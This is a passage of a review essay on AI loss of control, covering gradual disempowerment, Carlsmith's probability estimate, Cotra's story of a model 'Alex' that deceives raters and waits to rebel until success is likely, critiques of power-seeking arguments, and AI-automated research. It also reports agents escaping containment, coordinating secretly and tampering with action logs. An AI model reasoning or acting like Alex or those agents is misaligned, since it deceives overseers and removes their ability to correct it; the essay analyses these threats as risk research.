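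*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the quantity that such studies should measure as the difference between how well people decide without help after a period of using AI and how well they would have decided at that point if they had never used it. A negative value means they have lost skill. The Polish study had no comparable group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't separate this effect from other changes over the same months.

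Randomised trials avoid that problem but cover much shorter periods. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a series of them with 1,222 participants, on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI assistance. Once they lost it, they did significantly worse, and were more likely to give up, than people who had worked without it. Giving up may matter more than the lower scores, since relearning a job takes persistence.

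How people use AI also seems to matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, though their later performance was more closely related to how much of the reasoning they had kept doing themselves than to how often they had asked. These last two findings are correlational, and weaker solvers may have asked for more help.

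Failing to learn skills at all may deepen dependence on AI more than losing existing ones. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software engineers. Those who had AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they didn't work significantly faster. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared that they couldn't do parts of their job without AI, although others used it to learn about unfamiliar roles. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills even before AI can replace them, because training for a job that may soon vanish looks like a waste. If that happens, the invented firm would find few analysts to hire in its fifth year, however much it offered to pay.

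These studies show that people can get worse at a task, or fail to learn it, but not that a society can't recover the skill. An experienced doctor whose detection rate has dropped can still perform a colonoscopy and might improve again with practice. Recovery would take much longer in a field where, for 20 years, nobody had learned to work without AI.

### Whether owners and voters would keep control

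*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if people stop earning wages and AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn money, competition among cheap copies might keep their pay close to their running costs, and governments could tax the rest. Power would then become concentrated in a small group of people, which could be terrible for everyone else but wouldn't be an AI takeover.

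This reply largely assumes that alignment is solved, because it requires AI systems to invest faithfully on their owners' behalf. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that property owners can lose influence during rapid growth, but the entrepreneurs were also people, so it doesn't show how humans would lose power altogether.

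*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, expects people to keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. This expectation doesn't explicitly assume that alignment is solved, but it depends on laws still working when AI systems help to write, interpret and enforce them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that law and AI agents could change together until people could no longer take part in the legal system independently.

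Legal control also doesn't make a shutdown affordable. A government could order the invented firm to switch off its system in either year, but the order would cost about eleven times as much in the fifth year. If a whole economy depended on such systems, ministers might be unable to survive the consequences of a shutdown they had the legal right to order.

### Whether AI advisers and aligned systems would help

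People might use AI to see a loss of control coming. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. It argues that if these people had truthful and very capable AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. It guesses that, if alignment is solved, scenarios in which all humans lose power are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This reasoning depends on the advisers being honest, and making them honest is a large part of solving alignment.

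Kulveit (2025) accepts that personal AI advisers would help but doubts that they would be enough (*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*). Companies and states would have AI advisers too, and could pay for much more computing power. Today someone who sues a large company faces other people, and can sometimes outsmart them. A cheap personal AI would usually lose to an expensive corporate one. A company's systems could also share a strategy, while millions of personal advisers would serve people who wanted different things. Kulveit thinks people would need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

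This answer works better for ordinary citizens than for the few dozen leaders, who could afford the best advisers. To show that the leaders would lose control too, Kulveit must also claim that companies and states pursue aims separate from those of the people who run them. That is plausible for some large organisations, but it is much less obvious that their leaders would go along with those aims after an honest adviser had warned them that they would lose control.

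Others expect AI systems to reverse the drift. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that a halfway state would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would lose nearly everything. His argument requires systems good enough to improve their successors and people willing to use them for that, but it doesn't require perfect alignment.

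An aligned system might also refuse to displace people, depending on whose wishes it follows. A system aligned with the invented firm's managers would replace the analysts if the managers asked. One aligned with humanity might object, but the managers could then buy a more obedient product. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues say that matching each system to its designers' intentions isn't enough.

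According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), AI systems that didn't need people might still keep them comfortable if economic growth made this cheap and the systems' goals had a limit. Systems that always wanted more could outbid people for land, energy and materials however rich the world became. The argument that growth would protect people therefore assumes a partial solution to alignment, in which AI systems at least don't want everything.

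### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička's reply in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) doesn't assume that AI is aligned. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes it worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology, so he thinks a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. The conflict could begin before very advanced AI exists, just because people expect it to arrive.

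Jedlička doesn't predict that this opposition would succeed. He thinks the future could unfold in more ways than the gradual accounts allow, including some that involve major social conflict. The timing of the opposition would matter a great deal. If analysts and their customers objected in the invented firm's first year, they would be asking it to give up a few million dollars. By the fifth year, most of the analysts would have moved on, and the customers might be asking the firm to keep the system running.

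## Two arguments that join the conditions into a case for takeover

None of the five conditions alone explains why an AI system would try to take control or how it could succeed. Two influential arguments make a fuller case for active loss of control. Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the path to catastrophe into six premises and estimated how likely each was. His colleague Ajeya Cotra described how an imaginary company could train a helpful system that eventually takes over.

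### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers APS systems, which are named for their three properties. Advanced capability means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means that they make and carry out plans. Strategic awareness means that they understand what they could gain from having power over people.

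The table gives Carlsmith's credence (degree of belief) that each premise will be true by 2070, assuming the premises above it are true. The last column is not in the original report.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far | Conditions that affect it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | Competition |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Competition, dependence |
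| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways once deployed than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Competition, access, oversight |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Competition, access, number of copies, oversight |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Access, number of copies, oversight, dependence |
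| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% | None |

Takeover has already happened by the fifth premise. The sixth adds a judgment about how bad it would be.

Carlsmith warns against putting much weight on the 5%. The product ranged from about 0.1% with optimistic values for the premises to 40% with pessimistic ones, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood. The product also leaves out some routes to takeover, such as a system escaping during testing, before deployment. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these.

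In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. In November 2025, Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put the probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. That estimate has no end date and isn't limited to the six premises, so it isn't a direct update of the 5%.

The first two premises look much safer in late 2026 than they did in 2021. Several companies sell agents that plan and act, and OpenAI has paused training partly because a model might be critically good at cyberattacks. For someone who is certain of both premises and keeps Carlsmith's other credences, the result is

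0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

Even this may understate what the argument implies today. When Carlsmith assigned 40% to the third premise, he allowed for the possibility of 50 years of alignment research. Researchers will have far less time if APS systems arrive in the 2020s.

### How the conditions enter the argument

The third premise is about whether systems would seek power in the situations they actually meet after deployment, not in every imaginable situation. Whether they would depends partly on the people who deploy them. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor who wants money for himself. The client doesn't need to change the contractor's values, because the client can pay for the work, keep the company's bank account out of reach and rely on the law to discourage theft. But these precautions would work less well if the contractor were an expert hacker or very good at avoiding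 detection.

As in the race models, competition can lead an otherwise careful developer to deploy a system too early. More developers also means more variation in how careful they are. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all of them were would be only 36%. (These numbers are invented, and Carlsmith notes that developers' systems may succeed or fail together.)

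Carlsmith doesn't think competition will inevitably push AI developers into a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies also gain from being first, but regulation, liability and customers' demands keep their standards up. Safety failures can also be expensive. The 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. AI developers have similar reasons not to release a system that obviously misbehaves, so the danger comes mostly from systems that are useful and pass their tests.

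To show how hard it would be to resist using such systems, Carlsmith imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. They would design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gave them the right rewards, but they would seize power if that brought them more food. People would be tempted to use them during a pandemic even if they knew this, and anyone who refused might lose to a rival who used them.

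The damage in the fourth premise equals about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expects smaller incidents to come first and prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. People have held back from human cloning, and accidents led some countries to build fewer nuclear power stations. Carlsmith's credence in the fifth premise is only 40%, partly because of these precedents.

But warnings may not be enough. Developers could notice a problem without knowing how to solve it, or fix only its visible symptoms. If they penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems would make fewer visible mistakes, so a fall in incidents could mean either that alignment had improved or that the systems had become better at hiding misbehaviour. If a system had copied itself widely, removing it might require something as drastic as shutting down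 the internet, and people who depended on the internet might prefer to let the system keep some power.

To see how much the conditions could matter, suppose that a fierce race raises the third credence from 40% to 60%, and that weak oversight and heavy dependence do the same to the fifth. The product becomes

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 12%.

Each change multiplies the total by 1.5, so together they multiply it by 2.25. Fairly modest changes in two premises can therefore more than double the estimate. This is a sensitivity test and not a forecast, because nobody has measured how far a race would move the third premise, and 60% is only an example.

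### Cotra's imaginary company

Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, doesn't multiply probabilities. She argues that takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions all hold:

- AI companies race forward, training the most powerful models they can without pausing before those models could defeat humanity.
- One training method, which Cotra calls "human feedback on diverse tasks", keeps working as companies apply it to larger models and harder tasks, until the models can do advanced research by themselves.
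- Companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday use, but take only basic and obvious precautions against takeover.

Cotra considers the assumption about training plausible. She uses the other two, without claiming they are true, to work out what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent takeover.

In her story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do on a computer. It then practises a huge range of tasks, such as writing software, playing games and giving business advice. People or automated checks score the results, and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. Raters mark Alex down for lying or causing harm. When Magma's researchers find a fault, they add training to remove it and test again. Cotra expects this to eliminate most everyday problems, so Magma could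 believe in good faith that Alex was ready for release.

When raters make mistakes, a model can score higher by telling them what they believe than by telling the truth. Suppose raters score 1,000 answers, giving one point for each answer they think is right, and are wrong about 20 of the questions. (The scores here and below are invented.) A model that knows the truth and always tells it gets 980 points, while one that tells the raters what they believe gets 1,000. If the raters were wrong about only five questions, deception would still score higher. Even if they made no mistakes, honesty would only tie. Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, where Alex would do better by hiding any evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun.

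Alex can exploit such mistakes only if it knows a lot about itself and its raters. Cotra expects it to learn this easily, because it works with people constantly and has to understand machine learning well enough to do research in it. It would then "play the training game", which means behaving as its raters want when they can check and deceiving them when that earns a higher score. This might do little harm in the laboratory, where it would resemble employees flattering their managers.

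Once Alex is deployed, the same strategy leads to different actions. Magma puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research, including on better chips and better AI, which lets Magma run even more copies. Magma's staff soon understand as little of this work as someone from 1700 would understand of a sped-up film of the next three centuries, so they can reward Alex only for crude results, such as higher profits.

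Suppose that obedience now earns Alex 90 points out of 100, because people sometimes score it incorrectly. If Alex seized control of its own scoring, it would get 100, but a failed attempt would get 0. Trying is worth it only if the chance of success is above 90%. While Magma's engineers can switch Alex off, the chance is far lower, so Alex behaves well. Once its copies run much of the economy, the chance may rise above 90%, and Alex would then rebel without any change in its goals.

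Punishing failed attempts wouldn't solve this. If Alex lost 100 points for failing instead of earning 0, it would wait until its chance of success was above 95%. Cotra therefore expects penalties for early attempts to make Alex wait longer and leave researchers with fewer warnings.

Alex might not care about its score. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people want many other things, and training could also give Alex goals nobody intended. Cotra thinks most such goals would be easier to pursue without human control. Alex could turn out to care about people, but it would have had to deceive its raters to keep scoring well, just as an uncaring Alex would, so training wouldn't favor the caring version.

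This step has perhaps the least evidence behind it. It depends on training finding the highest-scoring strategy even when an honest one scores almost as well. Some researchers have told Cotra that honesty is a simpler strategy, so training might settle on it first and stay there. She thinks it is dangerous to rely on this possibility, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that the researchers are wrong.

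Karnofsky, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, also concludes that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems. The post explains why AI systems might aim to defeat humanity, which Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of copies does not.

### Which assumptions still hold in 2026

The racing assumption only partly describes 2026. OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. But OpenAI released its next model in November, the White House accord doesn't limit speed, and Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

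Developers still train models much as Cotra described, first to predict text and then with rewards to improve what they do. Cotra's sharp separation between laboratory and deployment fits less well, because OpenAI's agents reached the internet during a test and Claude works on the machines that train new models at Anthropic. Cotra used the separation to keep the story simple, but expected companies to train and deploy models continuously over many years. A gradual process gives people more chances to notice problems, but it also gives systems real access earlier.

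Of Cotra's assumptions, the basic safety effort fits current practice least well. Developers read models' written reasoning and test them for deception, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests. But if a developer responds to such a result by only penalising the behaviour it caught, it is doing what Magma does in Cotra's argument. Cotra suggests that a developer could go further by giving feedback on a model's internal computation, or by improving its supervision so much that models in training can't find ways to deceive it. The evidence that models are becoming harder to monitor suggests that supervision isn't yet keeping up.

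There is evidence for some steps in the story. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, as Alex would need to. However, a contributor to the online discussion *genericmodel's shortform* points out that models have kept up a pleasant character with surprising consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 behaved as if it cared about human values even in situations far from its training.

Cotra anticipated this dispute. A model that shares its developer's values and one that is waiting for an opportunity would both pass the same tests, so people could look at the same good behaviour and reach opposite conclusions for years. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence against Cotra's argument. It doesn't support the argument either, so the argument has to rely on its account of training.

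### Whether useful power leads to a takeover attempt

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that both formal and informal arguments for power-seeking establish much less than a takeover would require. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- Many agents would therefore try to get some power.
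- Many agents would try to get so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim is strong enough to support the argument, and it doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI system could want power but refuse to harm people to get it.

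Misalignment alone doesn't close this gap. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but harmless. To attempt a takeover, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that nothing outweighed it. Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals, but notes that many known examples involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. A modern language model can explain why that would be a mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

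Other researchers have tried to prove that we should expect AI systems to seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns agents that benefit from keeping their options open. In a simplified example, an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay switched on and choose among three others. The agent's favourite outcome requires staying on in 18 of the 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes. So if every ranking is equally likely, there is a three in four chance that the agent does better by avoiding shutdown.

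Thorstad argues that such theorems don't establish the strong claim either, and *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) makes the same criticism. In the example, avoiding shutdown keeps three options open, but the agent doesn't overpower anyone. Training also doesn't pick goals at random from every possible ranking. Elstner, in an online discussion, accepts that Turner's results concern a selection from many possible agents and don't show that any particular one will seek power. Elstner adds that later work by Victoria Krakovna applies more directly to agents that developers have trained.

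These objections do less damage to Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't depend on the theorems and needs only some deployed systems to seek power. Its fifth premise also concerns the systems' combined effect, and many systems that each took a limited amount of power could leave people with very little, even if none of them aimed to rule the world. But Thorstad's point still applies to the third premise, because a tendency to seek some power is much easier to produce than a willingness to disempower everyone.

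Cotra would reply that an honest model and Alex would both give GPT-4o's answer. A model can understand what people consider right without being motivated by it, and understanding its raters better would make it easier for the model to please them. She also doubts the comparison with people who refuse to commit crimes, because people under the near-total control of a group that didn't share their interests might rebel without being psychopaths. These points weaken Thorstad's evidence that models are safe, but they aren't evidence that models would rebel. OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had given them, which supports the claim that systems will seek some power, but they didn't try to take lasting control over people.

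### Whether multiplying premises makes the risk look too small

Other critics think Carlsmith's estimate is too low. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agrees that the chance of catastrophe is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". A common objection is that estimates of this kind commit what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy". Dividing an event into many steps and giving each a moderate probability produces a small overall probability, however likely the event really is.

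Splitting an argument into more premises can lower the probability it produces, partly because people are reluctant to say they are nearly certain of anything. If they give every premise 90%, six premises multiply to 53% and twelve to 28%, even though the longer list may only describe the same event in more detail.

People also find it hard to imagine how much they would learn if the earlier premises came true. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard or easy. If it is hard, three premises each have an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 20% chance. The chance that all three are true is

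0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%.

Someone who ignored the connection between the premises would give each one 50% and get 12.5%, less than half the correct answer. If the first premise is true, alignment is probably hard, so the second should get 68%. If both are true, the third should get about 76%. Multiplying 50%, 68% and 76% gives 26% again. The method is sound, but people may not raise the later probabilities enough.

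Carlsmith anticipated these objections. Each credence assumes that the earlier premises are true, which is partly why the fourth is high. To check the result, Carlsmith also tried three broader premises, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This is only weak confirmation, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep the numbers consistent. Using fewer premises can also mislead, since a single broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

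The estimate could also be too high. Carlsmith notes that detailed stories about the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people who discussed these questions with Carlsmith were already worried about them. So even if the multiplication biases the estimate downward, the estimate may not be too low overall.

### Without competition, or with strong oversight

If developers had no rivals, Carlsmith's third and fourth premises would be less likely, because a developer could delay a system it had doubts about without falling behind. If both credences halved, the product would fall from about 5% to 1.3%. Some risk would remain, since a lone developer might still be tempted by profit, prestige or a cure for cancer. In the 2025 post, Carlsmith argues that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence at present is that someone else might build it anyway. Without competition,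 that justification would disappear. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that rivals might also hold back if each expected the other to.

Strong oversight would affect more of the premises. Better tests would make unsafe systems less attractive to deploy, warnings would prevent some of the large failures, and people could stop more of the rest before they spread. If the third, fourth and fifth credences all halved, the product would be about 0.6%. Halving them would require oversight that still worked on systems trying to defeat it.

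Competition matters in Cotra's argument because it makes companies less likely to stop in time. Cotra expects someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race ahead, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. But no particular rival appears in Magma's story, and it would end the same way if Magma were a monopoly that kept building stronger models for profit.

Cotra thinks the kind of oversight matters more than the amount. Magma could hire ten times as many raters and still reward deception wherever they all made the same mistake. If its supervisors could reliably tell when Alex was deceiving them, even on work they couldn't do themselves, deception would no longer score higher than honesty. Cotra thinks other risks would remain even then.

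## How one condition can strengthen or offset another

If a race raises one of Carlsmith's six credences by 50% and weak oversight raises another by 50%, the estimate of catastrophe rises by a factor of 2.25. This assumes that the two conditions affect separate steps of a single path to takeover and that neither affects the other. In practice, two conditions may lead to takeover by different paths, or one may cause the other, and either would change the result.

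### Adding, multiplying and causing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of takeover is 1% with no race and good oversight, 3% with a race alone, and 2% with weak oversight alone. If the effects add, the risk with both conditions is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4%. If they multiply, it is 1 × 3 × 2 = 6%. The difference matters for deciding what to fix, because restoring good oversight during a race lowers the risk by one percentage point if the effects add and by three if they multiply.

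The effects of different conditions tend to add when each condition opens a separate route to takeover. For example, a system with access to cloud accounts might copy itself out of its developer's reach, while a tax agency that can't work without AI might lose control to a system that never sought it. The effects tend to multiply when the conditions affect successive steps of the same route. For example, if a monitor fails to notice new copies of a system, that matters only if the system can make copies.

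Now suppose that a race also causes weak oversight, which occurs 80% of the time with a race and 20% of the time without one. If the effects multiply, the average risk is

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 3% = 5.4% with a race, and

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.2% without one.

The race now makes takeover 4.5 times as likely, rather than three times, because it also weakens oversight. Doubling the 4.5 to account for weak oversight would count that effect twice.

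In Gan's model of three racing labs, two conditions interact even more strongly. The chance of catastrophe is 5.8% under a common rule, 12% if each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others, 33% if the labs only compete for the prize, and 75% if they do both. The combined risk would be 39% if the two effects added and 68% if they multiplied. This interaction follows from Gan's assumptions about labs, and nobody has observed it.

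Even with good data, researchers can disagree about how two risks interact. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes a 1979 study of American insulation workers, 276 of whom died of lung cancer. Smoking alone made lung cancer about 11 times as likely, and asbestos alone about five times. Workers exposed to both had 53 times the risk, close to the 56 expected if the two risks multiply and far above the 15 expected if they add. But *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, which combines 17 studies, reports a much weaker interaction. In the studies that followed groups of people over time, the joint risk was about nine times normal, close to the eight expected if the risks add and well below the 17 expected if they multiply.

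Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying every factor by default. If one factor is zero, the product is zero, so a formula that included access to tools would give any system without tools a risk of zero. Such a system could still cause harm through people who act on its advice. Multiplication can also produce a probability above 100% when the risk is already high, since six times 20% is 120%.

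Sienicki and Sienicki sketch an S-shaped formula in which the risk climbs steeply and then levels off. In its simplest version, each condition multiplies the odds of takeover. If a race triples the odds and weak oversight doubles them, together they raise a risk of 1% to 5.7% and a risk of 20% to 60%. The formula has not been fitted to any data.

### How pressure spreads from one condition to another

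In many of the interactions that writers on AI risk describe, one condition causes a change in another. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argued that racing and poor organisational safety reinforce each other. In one of their scenarios, a company cuts its spending on information security to keep up with rivals, and its model leaks to someone who wants to do harm. In another, a careless research team under pressure mistakes general capability gains for progress on safety. Its work speeds up development, which leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. Faster development also adds to the competitive pressure, so companies put even less effort into control.

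OpenAI's experience in 2026 only partly fits this pattern. Executives reportedly dismissed safety warnings before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, but the company slowed down afterwards, which eased the pressure instead of adding to it.

Competition can also widen AI systems' access. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, economic incentives, strategic pressure and the hope of a lasting advantage will influence when organisations use AI in critical infrastructure and AI research.

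*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a link between overburdened oversight and dependence. In its account, people who have too much AI output to verify take mental shortcuts and trust the AI too readily. If they rely on it for long enough, they lose skills and confidence, and so rely on it more. Experiments give some support for the loss of skill, at least over short periods, but research on whether a heavy workload makes people defer to AI is inconclusive.

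*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses safety engineering to examine how advanced AI could cause each part of a control system to fail, including the controller, the sensors that report to it and the actuators that carry out its commands. Most of the resulting scenarios involve several parts or the interactions between them, so inspectors who checked each part separately could miss the danger.

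### Knowing the danger without being able to stop

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, March 2025) presents a simple model of AI safety. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, where power includes the affordances the developer gives the AI. Its "safety range" extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely. In this model, the developer avoids disaster as long as its frontier stays within its safety range.

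Carlsmith describes three factors that help keep AI development within the range of capabilities a developer can handle safely. Safety progress extends that range, and risk evaluation helps the developer estimate where it ends. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or redirect development when safety requires it, which gives safety progress time to extend the range further.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this model to argue that knowing about a risk helps little if nobody can stop the system's development or release. A test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use if the developer will release it anyway. Monitoring may catch a system acting maliciously, but someone still has to withdraw it. Methods for using untrustworthy AI safely work only up to a certain level of capability, so they too eventually depend on someone holding back development. A race makes developers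 less likely to hold back, which reduces the value of the safety research that supporters of racing count on.

Better tests for dangerous models may add little protection if the developer still deploys most of the models they catch. Suppose the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, but the developer holds back only 10% of those caught. It then stops 9% of all dangerous models. Perfect tests would raise this to only 10%, while holding back half of the models caught by the existing tests would raise it to 45%.

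The calculation treats testing and restraint as independent, which they probably aren't. Evidence of danger can persuade people to stop, as it did when OpenAI paused training in August 2026 despite having close rivals. Good tests may therefore reduce the risk more than calculated, particularly if the results are public.

Restraint by one developer may also achieve little if others keep going. In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses "burning a lead", in which the leading developer slows down to work on safety until its rivals catch up. The size of its lead limits how much time this gives it. A developer that drops out of the race altogether has more time for safety research, but those still racing remain a danger.

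A country's decision to hold back can depend on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the first country expects its competitor to rush, it has good reason to rush as well. If it expects its competitor to hold back, rushing would raise the chance of extinction from 10% to 50%, an increase that could easily outweigh the benefits of winning.

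Restraint can also increase other risks. Carlsmith worries most that international limits would concentrate power over AI in too few hands, and that countries might unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments. A pause could create an "overhang", a backlog of progress that reaches an unprepared society when the pause ends.

The model is deliberately simple. It treats AI as either safe or unsafe, although the risk presumably rises gradually, and it ignores interactions between the risks that different developers create.

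### When any fault would be enough

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which any fault in an advanced AI system could set off a loss of control. A society in that state would have passed this kind of threshold.

AI systems could gain broad access in two ways. People might grant it because they misjudge the risk, accept the risk for the benefits, or feel they have to keep up with competitors. The systems might also widen their own access, for instance by exploiting security flaws. In both cases, access and capability accumulate until it matters little what triggers a takeover.

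Faults other than misalignment can also trigger a loss of control. Stix and colleagues give the example of some older GPT models, which explained the word "distribute" when users asked about a certain rare string of text. Because nobody can rule out such faults in advance, solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger. Models, uses and permissions also keep changing, and every deployment is another "roll of the dice". Stix and colleagues conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever.

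If malfunctions could occur every year, the total chance of losing control depends on how the yearly chance changes over time. If the yearly chance stays at 1%, the total reaches 63% after a century and 95% after three. But if safeguards improve so that the yearly chance falls by 5% each year, to 0.95% in the second year and about 0.9% in the third, the total never rises above roughly 18%, however many years pass.

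Stix and colleagues expect competition and economic pressure to raise the risk. But they think society might hold the danger in "perennial suspension" with monitoring, testing and emergency plans. If this works well enough, loss of control is no longer nearly certain.

The argument also relies partly on a definition. If a state of vulnerability is one in which any fault would be enough to cause loss of control, then a fault in that state must cause it. It is harder to establish whether society will ever be in such a state. A model that confuses two words doesn't resist correction, and people can usually shut down or restart a system that breaks. A malfunction is much more dangerous if people can't manage without the system, or if thousands of copies fail together. The argument is therefore most convincing when people depend on the systems and the systems share a design.

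Finally, loss of control here includes the "bounded" kind, which people could contain by making great sacrifices. Stix and colleagues also recommend assuming that society is in danger because nobody can prove that it is safe. That assumption may be sensible for disaster planning, but it doesn't show that a disaster is probable. Their reasoning gives good grounds to expect a serious incident eventually if safeguards don't keep improving, but much weaker grounds to expect a takeover.

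### AI that builds its successors

Competition pushes developers to automate AI research because doing so would give them a large advantage over their rivals. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI systems could then help to build better AI systems, which would do even more of the research.

AI could speed up research enormously. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

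Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the "returns to research effort", r, which compares the growth of the research workforce with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress eventually fades if r is below 1, continues at the same pace if r equals 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

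Faster research could weaken human oversight. Governments and companies would have less time to respond to each new system. People who no longer did the research would have fewer chances to notice problems and might eventually lose the expertise to fix them. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could then "poison" the development of its successors, perhaps by tampering with their training. A successor with hidden faults might carry out the next round of research under even weaker supervision.

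There is some evidence for parts of this sequence. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 agents to work in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. This shows that AI agents can get around containment and try to mislead the people who check their work, but not that they would corrupt a successor, which Chan and colleagues present only as a possibility. The estimates of r measure how fast research could go, not how much oversight would suffer.

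Chan and colleagues are also cautious about the speed. They give several reasons why the loop might slow down:

- New ideas get harder to find, and extra researchers may duplicate one another's work.
- Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and both may run short.
- Some research tasks may be hard to automate.
- Some steps take time whoever does them. Training a frontier model, for example, can take three months or more.

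Computing power may be the most important of these limits. The sparse data available suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as frontier models grow. Nobody knows yet whether they do. The productivity gains so far are also too small to set off an explosion, though Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably getting close.

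AI could speed up safety work too. AI systems have already found better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts. In cybersecurity, which is largely digital, defences might advance as fast as attacks. Defences against a new virus would have more trouble keeping up, since someone has to manufacture vaccines and give them to people one by one.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that feedback can dampen a problem as well as amplify it, and that even reinforcing effects may have a limit. For example, if each round of automation weakened oversight by half as much as the round before, the total loss would never exceed twice the first loss, but if every round did as much damage as the first, oversight would eventually fail. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

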